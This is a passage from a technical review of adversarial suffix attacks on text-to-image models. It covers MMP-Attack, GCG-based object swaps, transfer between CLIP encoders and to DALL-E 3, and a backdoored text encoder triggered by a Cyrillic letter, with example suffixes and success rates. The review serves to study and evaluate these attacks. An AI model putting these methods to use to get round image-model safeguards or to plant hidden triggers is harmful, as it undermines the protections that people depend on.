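Yang and colleagues tested the attack on five COCO categories: car, dog, person, bird and knife. They paired each category, as the original object, with each of the other four as the target, which gave 20 pairs. For each pair they made one suffix and used it to generate 100 pictures, or 2,000 pictures per model. They then used an object detector, Faster R-CNN, to check every picture for both objects. This is a better test than the CLIP classifier used by Zhang and colleagues, because the attack does not optimise against anything like Faster R-CNN.

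| Model | Method | Original object gone | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No suffix | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Four random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| | QF-Attack, adapted | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| | MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 49.9% | 51.0% | 43.2% |
| | MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | No suffix | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| | Four random tokens | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
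| | QF-Attack, adapted | 18.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| | MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 47.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| | MMP-Attack | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

In unattacked images, the detector rarely missed the original object or detected an unrequested target, so its errors can explain very little of the result. Adding random tokens had almost no effect.

MMP-Attack's failures on version 1.4 were pictures with both objects (5.4% of all its pictures), neither object (10.2%), or only the original (2.6%). The adapted QF-Attack put the target in 27.4% of its pictures, but nearly half of those still contained the original object, so adding an object is a good deal easier than replacing one.

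Yang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 using results from version 1.4, which may slightly inflate the 81.8%. The same weight did even better on version 2.1, so the effect cannot be large. A bigger limitation is that each average depends on only 20 suffixes, however many pictures they made from each.

Zhang and colleagues' five-token suffixes had put the target in only 17.9% of pictures on the same version 2.1. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Theirs were full sentences, while "a photo of car" has only one word for the suffix to overcome.

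### Four words that make a bird together

When the goal was to turn a car into a bird, the search on version 1.4 found the prompt "a photo of car rwby migration reed mone". All four pictures that Yang and colleagues show for this prompt contain birds. When they added each of the four tokens by itself, the model drew a car every time.

Yang and colleagues describe all four tokens as unrelated to birds. That is doubtful for "migration", and also for reeds, since many birds live in them and some are named after them. "Rwby" is the title of an animated series, but it also appeared in two of the other three bird suffixes for this model, so the encoder may connect it with birds in a way a person would not guess.

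Weak associations can add up, as a simple sum shows. Suppose the word "car" contributes 3 units of "car" to the prompt's embedding, and each added token contributes 1 unit of "bird" plus something irrelevant. "Car" leads 3 to 1 after one added token, but "bird" leads 4 to 3 after four, and the irrelevant parts may point in different directions and partly cancel. The real encoder mixes words at every layer instead of simply adding them, but the search can exploit both the accumulation and the cancellation.

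The denoising network still receives the original state for "car", but because the prompt is so short, the suffix can change 72 of the 77 token states. These include the end-of-text and padding states, which Yi and colleagues found very influential.

Yang and colleagues show only one picture for each token on its own and none for pairs or triples, so it is unclear whether all four tokens are needed to produce the bird. If they are, a filter that checks tokens one at a time could not catch this suffix without also blocking harmless words such as "migration".

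### Using a suffix on other objects

Two of the suffixes for birds looked alike. One of them, "wild blers rwby migrant", was for replacing a person, and Yang and colleagues wondered whether it would replace other things too. They tested each of the 20 suffixes for version 1.4 on the three categories that were neither its original object nor its target, with 100 pictures for each. The table below shows the share of pictures in which the target appeared and the object named in the prompt did not.

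| Target | Made to replace a car | Made to replace a person | Made to replace a bird | Made to replace a dog | Made to replace a knife | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | – | 58.3% | 66.0% | 39.7% | 34.0% | 49.5% |
| Person | 66.0% | – | 76.7% | 99.0% | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 54.7% | 93.3% | – | 69.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Dog | 52.3% | 41.3% | 62.0% | – | 86.3% | 60.5% |
| Knife | 88.7% | 89.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% | – | 81.8% |

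The suffixes averaged 68.5% on other objects, compared with 81.8% on the objects they were made for. This transfer makes sense because the loss rewards resemblance to the target and contains nothing specific to the car or person being replaced. "Wild blers rwby migrant" reached 93.3% on the other objects, while the car-to-bird suffix reached 54.7% and seems to depend more on the word in front of it.

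An attacker could therefore reuse a good suffix without running a new search. However, all the prompts in this test were "a photo of" plus one noun, so the results do not show that a suffix would still work in a differently worded prompt. The 400-prompt experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, since the template strongly affects the text embedding.

### Can a picture be a target for a text?

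MMP-Attack depends on the image vector being a sensible target for a prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that it is, because CLIP gives matching pictures and texts a higher similarity than mismatched ones. But matching pairs can still be far apart. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions, and found that the images and texts occupy completely separate regions. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart.

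Random captions had an average similarity of 0.51 to each other. By this measure, a caption about a car can easily be closer to a caption about a bird than the photograph of the bird is. No suffix can make the prompt's vector match the picture's.

According to Liang and colleagues, this "modality gap" arises because the two encoders start with random weights that place their outputs in different narrow regions, and the training loss then keeps the outputs apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that other researchers doubt that the starting weights matter.

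The effect on the attack depends on the gap's shape. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, describe the vector $x$ of a picture and the vector $y$ of its matching text by

$$x=y+c+\epsilon,$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The similarity of a prompt $v$ to the picture is then $v\cdot y+v\cdot c+v\cdot\epsilon$. If $c$ is at right angles to all the differences between texts, the middle term is the same for every suffix. The picture would then rank suffixes just as its ideal caption would, apart from the noise. On COCO, the gap had an average length of 0.83 with very little variation and was close to perpendicular, and *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also reports nearly the same gap for all pairs.

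Newer measurements suggest that "nearly" matters. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, split each vector into a component $\beta$ along the main direction of the gap and a remainder, marked $\perp$:

$$x\cdot v=x_{\perp}\cdot v_{\perp}+\beta_x\,\beta_v .$$

This attack uses one picture and many texts, so $\beta_x$ is fixed but $\beta_v$ varies by text. Suppose $\beta_x=0.4$. A suffix with a remainder score of 0.30 and $\beta_v=-0.25$ scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 overall. Another with a remainder score of 0.28 and $\beta_v=-0.15$ scores 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22, so it ranks higher even though it resembles the bird less.

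In tests of image classification, where CLIP also compares one image with many texts, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average gap component from the image embedding. This changed 27% of the predictions, correcting 5.8% of the examples and spoiling 7.8%, so average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. The gap therefore affects which text scores highest, though not always for the worse. A search through thousands of odd suffixes offers more opportunities to exploit the gap than a short list of class names does.

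Yang and colleagues also justify the image target with a stronger assumption, that the generator would draw the target if given the image vector in place of the text vector. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy tested this kind of swap on other systems. A captioning model they trained only on text vectors scored 13.0 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, when given image vectors. Subtracting the average vector of each type raised the score to 25.2, and also adding noise during training raised it to 93.3. They then tested the reverse, training an image generator on image vectors and giving it text vectors. Its FID improved from 29.8 to 21.7 when they subtracted the averages, and to 19.6 when they also added noise.

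Image and text vectors are poor substitutes for each other without some correction. MMP-Attack can still work because the denoising network never receives the image vector. The attack uses that vector only to rank suffixes, and the detector's results show that the ranking is good enough. The small text term may help partly because it moves the target back towards the region where text vectors lie, rather than because the sentence adds information about birds.

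An attacker could shift the reference vector by the average gap before the search and see if the suffixes improve. According to *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), a smaller gap does not always make CLIP perform better, so the outcome is hard to predict.

### How much of the lead comes from the image target?

QF-Attack was designed to spoil pictures, so Yang and colleagues had to change it considerably for this comparison. Their version moves the prompt towards "a photo of [target]" instead of away from the original. They let it add 32 characters instead of five and gave it 500 rounds of 20 candidates, ten times the original number. Both attacks therefore make 10,000 passes through the text encoder, although MMP-Attack also calculates a gradient each time.

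The budget was generous, but the comparison changes three things at once. The adapted QF-Attack has only a text target, its genetic search doesn't use gradients, and it assembles characters instead of choosing whole words. Any of these could have hurt its performance, so its 14.2% is weak evidence against text targets.

A January 2025 revision added a better baseline, adapted from MMA-Diffusion, an attack other researchers built for a different purpose. This baseline has the same text target as the adapted QF-Attack but uses gradients to choose tokens. It took about 12 minutes per suffix, twice as long as MMP-Attack, and succeeded in 43.2% of pictures on version 1.4 and 29.9% on version 2.1.

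Using a different search with the same text target narrowed the gap between QF-Attack and MMP-Attack by 29 of 67.6 percentage points on version 1.4, and by 24.4 of 80.9 points on version 2.1. In these comparisons, the image target can account for at most the remaining 38.6 and 56.5 points, some of which may come from differences between the two gradient searches.

Running MMP-Attack's own search with the text target alone would show whether adding the image target helps. The closest test varied the weights, but it kept the image term at full strength and raised the text weight only until the two were equal.

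## Why swapping one object for another often works in only one direction

An attack's average success rate can hide a large difference between a swap and its reverse. In a paper published in December 2023 and revised in 2024, Shahgir and colleagues added suffixes to "A horse swimming in a lake." to make Stable Diffusion draw a swan, and nine of ten suffixes worked. When they tried to turn the swan into a horse, all ten failed. They examined what the successful swaps have in common.

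With only ten suffixes per direction, a swap with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten times about one time in 20. Chance is not a plausible explanation for nine successes against none, but it could explain smaller gaps, such as seven successes against five for swapping a man and a woman reading in a library. Swaps between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

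### A score that covers all the token states

The attacker's target is a complete sentence that differs from the original only in the object. The search looks for the five-token suffix with the highest score

$$S(x)=\cos\big(H(x_T),H(x)\big)-\cos\big(H(x_O),H(x)\big),$$

where $x_T$ is the target sentence, $x_O$ is the original and $x$ is the original plus the suffix. $H$ joins all 77 token states end to end into one long vector.

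PEZ and MMP-Attack must use the pooled embedding because they compare the prompt with a picture, but this search compares only texts. In "A swan swimming in a lake.", the first eight states belong to the start token, the six words and the full stop, and the suffix can't change them. The next five belong to the suffix, and the last 64 are end-of-text and padding states, which all depend on the suffix. The score therefore mostly measures whether those 64 states resemble the ones that follow the target sentence.

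Measuring that seems sensible, since Yi and colleagues found that the end states largely determine a picture's overall shape. But Shahgir and colleagues did not run the same search on the pooled embedding, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Subtracting the similarity to the original also helps with the shared wording that made text a weak target for MMP-Attack. In the made-up example of the car and the bird, the useful suffix lowered the similarity to the target text from 0.94 to 0.86, but it lowered the similarity to the original more, from 1 to 0.69. The target similarity minus the original similarity therefore rose from −0.06 to 0.17.

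The target sentence would score only 0.06 in this example. A search can therefore overshoot the target and end at a prompt that doesn't closely resemble either sentence. When Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin, some pictures showed people in a forest instead. They attribute such failures to searches that got stuck before reaching the target, but overshooting could also cause these failures.

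### Greedy coordinate gradient search

To find the suffix, Shahgir and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, which other researchers had developed earlier in 2023 to attack language models. PEZ adds up small steps in continuous vectors, whereas GCG always works with real tokens. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it, each round has three steps:

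1. The search uses the gradient to estimate, for every place in the suffix, how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss (here, the score with its sign reversed).
2. It keeps the most promising tokens for each place and builds new prompts from them.
3. It runs these prompts through the encoder and continues with the best one.

In the three-word example used for PEZ, the gradient at "car" was (−10, 0). Replacing "car", at (0, 0), with "bicycle", at (5, 0), would change the loss by an estimated −10 × 5 = −50. The estimated change for "bird", at (0, 5), is 0. GCG would therefore try "bicycle" in the first round, whereas PEZ needed three updates to reach it. These estimates are unreliable over long jumps, so the third step checks them against the real loss. Shahgir and colleagues tested 512 prompts in each of 100 rounds, or 51,200 prompts per suffix.

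Standard GCG changes one token per new prompt, while the variant used here can change several. It replaces all five suffix tokens at first, then gradually lowers the chance of replacing each one to 25%. At that point, about 24% of the new prompts ($0.75^5$) are unchanged copies of the current one, so the search is very unlikely to lose a good suffix. In 1,000 attacks each, the variant succeeded 26.4% of the time and the one-token version 24.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

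Shahgir and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing CLIP to a bag of words, meaning that it largely ignores word order. If order matters little, several changes that each help separately should also help together. The comparison comes from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues. They gave CLIP a picture and two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs and 62% when the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, while guessing would score 50%. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues argue that CLIP can do well in training without learning word order, because the words alone are usually enough to pick out the right caption.

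Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that, on pictures of simple shapes, CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. Yet a simple classifier given only CLIP's text vectors identified each object's colour with 100% accuracy, even for combinations absent from its training. The text vectors thus preserve which colour belongs to which object, but this information is lost when CLIP compares a text with a picture.

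The bag-of-words explanation fits this attack poorly because the attack's score compares texts only with other texts. If changing several tokens at once does help, a simpler explanation may be that a suffix of five unrelated words has no grammar to disrupt.

### Two measures that predict success

The 100 hand-made test pairs came from 50 pairs of sentences, each attacked in both directions. For each direction, Shahgir and colleagues made ten suffixes and used Stable Diffusion 2.1-base to generate five pictures per suffix. A suffix succeeded if most of its pictures matched the target sentence and not the original. The success rate was 26.4% on these pairs and 18.9% on another 1,000 pairs based on COCO captions. Yang and colleagues reported much higher rates for MMP-Attack, but on a different test with very short prompts.

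Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that perplexity would explain the difference between directions. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A sentence's perplexity is 10 if the language model gives every token a probability of one tenth, and lower if the sentence is more natural. Across all the swaps, the difference in perplexity was almost unrelated to success, with a correlation of 0.05 and a rank correlation of −0.06, although the swan swap was easier towards the more natural sentence, as expected.

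Two other measures worked better. One is the base success rate, the share of pictures that show the target when the prompt is the target sentence alone. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 pictures per sentence and set the threshold for a high rate at 90%. Stable Diffusion often failed to draw "a dragon guarding a treasure" even when prompted for it directly, so a suffix has little chance of producing it.

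The other measure shows which object the model favours when the noun is missing. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, in effect writing "A ___ swimming in a lake", and compared this blank sentence $x_B$ with the other two:

$$\Delta_2=d(x_T,x_B)-d(x_O,x_B),\qquad d(a,b)=1-\cos\big(H(a),H(b)\big).$$

A negative value means that the blank sentence is closer to the target. (The paper prints the formula with similarities instead of distances, which would reverse the sign, but only distances fit the measure's name and the reported results.)

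With this definition, $\Delta_2$ equals $-S(x_B)$, the negative of the attack's score for the blank sentence. A negative $\Delta_2$ therefore means that deleting the original object alone would raise the attack's score above zero. Reversing the swap flips the sign of $\Delta_2$, so one direction of a pair always scores higher than the other. An attacker can compute $\Delta_2$ from the encoder alone, while measuring the base success rate requires images from the victim model.

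The table shows the results for the hand-made pairs, including a repeat of the whole experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Base success rate of the target | Blank sentence closer to | Swaps, version 2.1 | Success, version 2.1 | Swaps, version 1.4 | Success, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Target | 27 | 60.0% | 19 | 55.3% |
| High | Original | 31 | 17.2% | 24 | 25.0% |
| Low | Target | 23 | 17.4% | 31 | 11.9% |
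| Low | Original | 19 | 4.7% | 26 | 6.2% |

On version 2.1, attacks succeeded 60% of the time when both conditions were favourable and about 5% of the time when neither was. The pattern was similar on version 1.4, which has a different text encoder, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. The measures are less reliable for predicting whether an individual swap will work. Shahgir and colleagues describe the correlation with success as moderate for $\Delta_2$ and weak for the base success rate.

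The blank sentence may matter because its words stay in the prompt. A suffix can't remove "swimming in a lake", which probably favours a swan over a horse.

### Suffixes that name the target

Many of the suffixes contained the target word or a close relative of it. The prompt "A guitar in a music store." produced a piano when the suffix "serendipity upright three bank piano" was added. When Shahgir and colleagues blocked the word "castle", the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort", or built the word from pieces such as "cast" and "le". When they allowed only single keyboard characters, as in QF-Attack, the suffixes could remove a young man from a picture with a snake but could not move a bee from a flower to a leaf.

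They report that blocking the target word did not make the attack less effective. *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech* (Shahariar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on Stable Diffusion 1.5, found that it did. With ten-token suffixes, noun swaps succeeded for 65% of pairs when the target word was allowed and 51% when it was blocked. These rates are not comparable with the 26.4%, because the follow-up counted a pair as a success if any one of five suffixes worked.

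If a prompt contains both "guitar" and "piano", an image of just a piano is wrong only because it leaves out the guitar. The direction in which a swap works may therefore depend partly on which object wins the competition for space that Du and colleagues observed in the denoising network.

An experiment by Shahariar and colleagues fits this explanation. They repeated Du and colleagues' test on their successful attacks, encoding the original prompt and the suffix separately before joining the states, and the pictures still matched the target. If a swan's outline forms earlier than a horse's, the picture could show a swan whether the word is in the original prompt or the suffix. The swap would then work in only one direction, though neither team tested this.

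The suffix sometimes changes the image only partly. When Shahariar and colleagues tried to replace a car with a motorcycle, the image often showed both. When they tried to change a swan's colour, they often got a swan that was partly white and partly black. Verbs are less easily mixed, since a person can't stand and lie down at once, and they were also much harder to swap.

### How far to trust CLIP as the judge

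Before grading thousands of pictures automatically, Shahgir and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels. Three people marked whether each of 200 pictures matched the original sentence, the target, both or neither. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the three. The three-way test sorts pictures into those that match only the target, those that match only the original, and all others, while the two-way test records only whether the attack succeeded.

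| Judge | Accuracy, three-way | Accuracy, two-way |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP, higher resolution | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Shahgir and colleagues asked two vision-language models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, whether the picture matched a sentence, yes or no. For CLIP, they set a threshold on its similarity scores. They chose the threshold that agreed best with the human answers, so even these low figures probably overstate CLIP's agreement with people. They used InstructBLIP for their main results.

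If about a quarter of the 200 pictures showed a successful swap, as in the main experiment, an accuracy of 0.70 would be lower than the roughly 0.75 a judge would get by rejecting every picture.

Errors of this size could also have hidden the paper's main finding. Suppose a judge misjudges 30% of the successes and 30% of the failures. A true success rate of 60% would then appear as 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, and a true rate of 5% would appear as 32%. Most of the difference between the best and worst groups of swaps would disappear.

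This matters for earlier attacks that were graded with CLIP, including ATM and the targeted attack of Zhang and colleagues, but the error rate depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the classifier rarely gave false positives on clean prompts, but pictures in which one object has only partly replaced another are harder to judge.

CLIP can also rank groups of attacks correctly while misjudging many of the pictures. Shahariar and colleagues graded their attacks with CLIP, then asked two people to check 15 pairs for each kind of word. These are the results with the target word allowed:

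| Word swapped | Success according to CLIP | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65% | 87% |
| Proper noun | 40% | 53% |
| Adjective | 29% | 33% |
| Verb | 15% | 27% |
| Numeral | 13% | 13% |
| Adverb | 3% | 7% |

Both columns have the same order, and their correlation is 0.988. But people accepted noticeably more of the noun swaps than CLIP did, so CLIP's errors do not always inflate an attack's success. The two columns also cover different samples, which may explain some of the gap.

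When the CLIP model that scores the images is the same one the attacker optimised against, its errors may also be related to the attack. Scoring with a different CLIP model reduces this risk, and *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) does this "to avoid circular evaluation" in its work on training image models. But another CLIP model is likely to share the family's general weaknesses, which according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) include word order, negation and counting. CLIP scores therefore may not reliably show whether an attack has turned three apples into five.

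More recent comparisons with human ratings also give reasons for caution about CLIP scores. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias, people's quality ratings fell by an average of 44.2% as a model repeatedly edited its pictures, while the average CLIP score rose slightly. *KnowVis* (2026) tested pictures that require knowledge of the world and found rank correlations between CLIP scores and human judgments ranging from −0.12 to 0.22 across three fields.

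Vision-language models have become better at judging generated pictures. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), their ratings of how well a picture fits its prompt had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, about as high as the correlation between different people's ratings. They still overlooked defects such as unreadable text, but that matters less for deciding whether a picture shows a swan or a horse.

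## Whether the prompts still work on other models

Whether a suffix made for one version of Stable Diffusion also works on other image models depends first on which text encoders those models contain. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers moved from a single CLIP encoder to combinations of CLIP with much larger language models. In the table, CLIP-L is OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and CLIP-G is a larger encoder from OpenCLIP.

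| Model | Text encoders | Match with a suffix made on CLIP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP-L | Same encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Different CLIP encoder |
| SDXL | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | Same encoder plus one other |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | Same encoder plus two others |
| Imagen | T5-XXL | No CLIP encoder |

FLUX.1 has two text encoders and HiDream-I1 has four, and each set includes a large language model. Newer models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 encode the prompt with large language models instead of CLIP.

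### The same encoder with another denoising network

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same text encoder but different denoising networks. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for everything that comes after the encoder in each model. From a prompt $x$ and starting noise $z$, they produce the pictures

$$G_1(z,E(x))\quad\text{and}\quad G_2(z,E(x)).$$

The term $E(x)$ is the same set of 59,136 numbers in versions 1.4 and 1.5, provided that both models take the token states from the same layer. If a suffix produces a bird in version 1.4 but not in version 1.5, the cause must therefore be version 1.5's denoising network.

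Repeating an encoder-only search for version 1.5, with the same starting tokens and settings, would give the same suffix. The suffix is therefore no better suited to version 1.4 than to version 1.5, which might even respond to it more strongly. Version 1.4 influences the search only indirectly. For example, Yang and colleagues looked at that model's pictures when they set the weight between MMP-Attack's two targets.

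ATM and the method of Maus and colleagues use generated pictures during the search, so they can exploit peculiarities of one denoising network. Their prompts may therefore lose more of their effect on a different network.

The formula does not show how differently two denoising networks respond to the same token states. Yang and colleagues tried their suffixes on a second model, but its encoder and denoising network were both different. The effect of changing only the denoising network could be tested without a new search, by entering the 20 suffixes for version 1.4 into version 1.5, making 100 pictures from each, and counting the successes.

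Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on their own pictures. If this training changes only the denoising network, the attacker's copy of the text encoder still matches the victim's exactly. A briefly trained version will probably respond to most suffixes much as the original did, while one trained for a long time on a single subject might draw that subject whatever the suffix. Some developers also fine-tune the text encoder, which Chen and colleagues note can improve the pictures. The attacker's copy is then similar to the victim's encoder but no longer identical.

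Prompts made on a public encoder have also weakened safety measures in image models that keep that encoder.

### From one CLIP encoder to another

Yang and colleagues used suffixes made on version 1.4's encoder to attack version 2.1, then did the reverse. They call this a black-box attack because the attacker has a CLIP model but not the victim's.

| Suffixes made on | Pictures made by | Original object gone | Original gone and target present |
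|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| Version 2.1 | Version 1.4 | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 | 72.3% | 50.4% |

The fairest comparison is between two sets of suffixes on the same victim model, because both then use the same denoising network. Searching with the wrong encoder lowered the success rate by 36 percentage points on version 2.1 and by 15 on version 1.4. Much of the effect still remained, since almost no pictures met both conditions without a suffix.

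On both versions, the transferred suffixes also did better than the adapted MMA-Diffusion attack, even though that attack had searched on the victim's own encoder. In this test, the quality of the search mattered more than using the victim's CLIP encoder.

Suffixes transferred from version 2.1 to version 1.4 removed the original object about as often as suffixes transferred the other way. Among the pictures where the object disappeared, the target appeared in 94% of those made with version 1.4 but only 70% of those made with version 2.1.

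The words in the suffixes may explain this. The bird suffixes for version 2.1 all name a bird, which any encoder trained on captioned photographs is likely to recognise. Most of those for version 1.4 rely partly on "rwby", which perhaps only OpenAI's encoder links to birds. Success rates for each target would help test this explanation, but Yang and colleagues give only averages.

The difference between the directions may also be partly chance. Each average covers 20 suffixes, so three or four that worked in one direction and failed in the other would account for the whole 16.4-point gap. There is hardly any gap when Yang and colleagues use BLIP, another vision-language model, to score how well each picture matches "a photo of" plus the target's name. Transferred suffixes achieved 52% of the usual gain in this score on version 2.1 and 55% on version 1.4.

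Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two encoders share a token vocabulary. Transfer does not strictly require a shared vocabulary, because the attacker passes on text, which the second model's tokenizer splits in its own way. A common word such as "terrier" would probably stay whole under a different vocabulary, while an odd fragment such as "blers" might break into different pieces. Even with identical vocabularies, each encoder learns its own vectors for the tokens, so the attacker has to rely on the two encoders having learned similar associations.

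The partial transfer agrees with what Kim and colleagues found when they recovered prompts with mismatched CLIP encoders. Both results concern encoders trained in the same way on the same kind of data, so they provide little evidence about encoders trained on text alone.

### When a service rewrites the prompt

Yang and colleagues also tried suffixes from version 1.4 on two commercial services, Imagine Art and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They show two successes on DALL-E 3. In one, a bird replaced a person, and in the other, a dog replaced a knife. They don't report how often the attack succeeded.

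DALL-E 3 adds an obstacle that the Stable Diffusion tests did not include. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt, and the image model receives only the new version. With $R$ for the rewriting step, the picture is

$$G\big(z,E(R(x))\big).$$

When a language model rewrites the prompt before the text encoder runs, the denoising network never receives the $E(x)$ that the attacker optimised. If the language model drops four strange words from the end of the prompt, this removes the attack. If it keeps them but adds a long description of the original object, the suffix has to counteract much more text.

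Rewriting can also help the attacker, which makes the two successes hard to interpret. The knife-to-dog suffix for version 1.4 was "terriers staffers portrait django". A language model could reasonably rewrite "a photo of knife terriers staffers portrait django" as a prompt for a portrait of a terrier. The dog would then come from the ordinary meaning of "terriers" rather than from a weakness in a CLIP encoder.

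Submitting the same request in ordinary words, such as "a photo of a knife, terrier portrait", could separate these explanations. If that also produced a dog, the optimised suffix would have added nothing. The bird example is harder to explain this way because its suffix, "wild blers rwby migrant", does not name a bird, although "wild" and "migrant" together might suggest one.

### Attacking several encoders at once

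SDXL contains both CLIP-L and CLIP-G, so a prompt edit has to work on two encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for edits that lower the average similarity across both:

$$\min_{x'}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(f_1(x),f_1(x')\big)+\cos\big(f_2(x),f_2(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs of the two encoders, $x$ is the original caption and $x'$ is the edited one. The attacker runs both encoders on every candidate but still does not need the denoising network.

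Averaging the similarity across two encoders can lead the search to choose the less damaging edit. Suppose one edit lowers the similarity to 0.2 on CLIP-L and 0.9 on CLIP-G, and another lowers it to 0.6 on both. The averages are 0.55 and 0.6, so the search selects the first edit. But if the denoising network depends mainly on CLIP-G, the second edit would do more damage to the picture. The attacker could give CLIP-G more weight, but would first have to know how much the network depends on it.

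Abad Rocamora and colleagues change characters inside the caption, which probably makes their task easier. A misspelling that breaks up "bicycle" can disrupt both encoders, but a suffix such as "rwby migration reed mone" depends on associations that a second encoder may not have learned.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each encoder matters in Stable Diffusion 3 using a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the encoders instead of searching for a prompt. An altered encoder behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks just like the Latin "o". It then produces roughly the output that the original encoder would give for a different prompt chosen by the attacker.

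They altered each of the three encoders separately and generated pictures with every combination of altered and unaltered encoders. When only CLIP-G is altered, for example, it represents a cat while CLIP-L and T5-XXL still represent the dog in the prompt. The pictures show which encoders determine what appears in the image. The table gives the smallest set of altered encoders that matched the effect of altering all three.

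| Aim | Smallest sufficient set | Success with that set | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a dog with another object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% |
| Replace the whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The two CLIP encoders together achieved 70% when replacing the whole scene. T5-XXL therefore has a large influence on the overall scene, although it did not affect which object replaced the dog once CLIP-G had been altered.

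These results roughly indicate the most a prompt attack on one encoder could achieve. A suffix can only push an encoder's output towards that of the target sentence, and in CLIP it cannot change the states of the words before it, whereas an altered encoder has neither limit. If CLIP-G's output alone can determine which object appears, an attacker who wants to swap objects in Stable Diffusion 3 may not have to shift T5-XXL's output towards the target.

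A suffix reused from Stable Diffusion 1.4 might have only a limited effect on a model with three encoders, even if it worked perfectly on CLIP-L. CLIP-L is the smallest of the three, and altering it alone did not match the full attack for any of the four aims. The suffix could still affect CLIP-G to some extent, since suffixes also transferred between the CLIP encoders of versions 1.4 and 2.1.

The object tests were narrow because every prompt contained a dog. Chen and colleagues used automatic methods to judge success. For objects and styles, they trained a CLIP classifier for each target, which should be more reliable than an ordinary CLIP score. For actions and whole scenes, they asked a version of BLIP a yes-or-no question about the picture.

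An experiment with pictures instead of prompts suggests that having several encoders does not make a model harder to attack, even when the attacker misleads only one of them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied language models that accept pictures through a vision encoder. They attacked each model by changing the pixels of photographs by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and measured the quality of the resulting captions.

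They tested ordinary CLIP, a more robust encoder called AdvXL-G, and the two together in one model:

| Vision encoder | CIDEr score, unaltered photographs | CIDEr score, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| Both | 125.9 | 18.1 |

Adding CLIP to the robust encoder improved captions for ordinary photographs but removed nearly all of the protection. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the robustness of the whole model. Their attacker could calculate gradients through the complete model, so the result does not directly apply to an attacker who has only the encoders. But it shows that a robust encoder does not reliably compensate for a fragile one.

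### Models without a CLIP encoder

The argument for using a copy of the encoder applies equally to any frozen public language model, such as the T5-XXL encoder in Imagen.

Some of the attacks would need a different target with T5-XXL, because it has no matching image encoder. MMP-Attack and the targeted attack of Zhang and colleagues both compare a prompt with pictures, so the attacker would have to use a sentence as the target instead, as Shahgir and colleagues did. QF-Attack would need no target.

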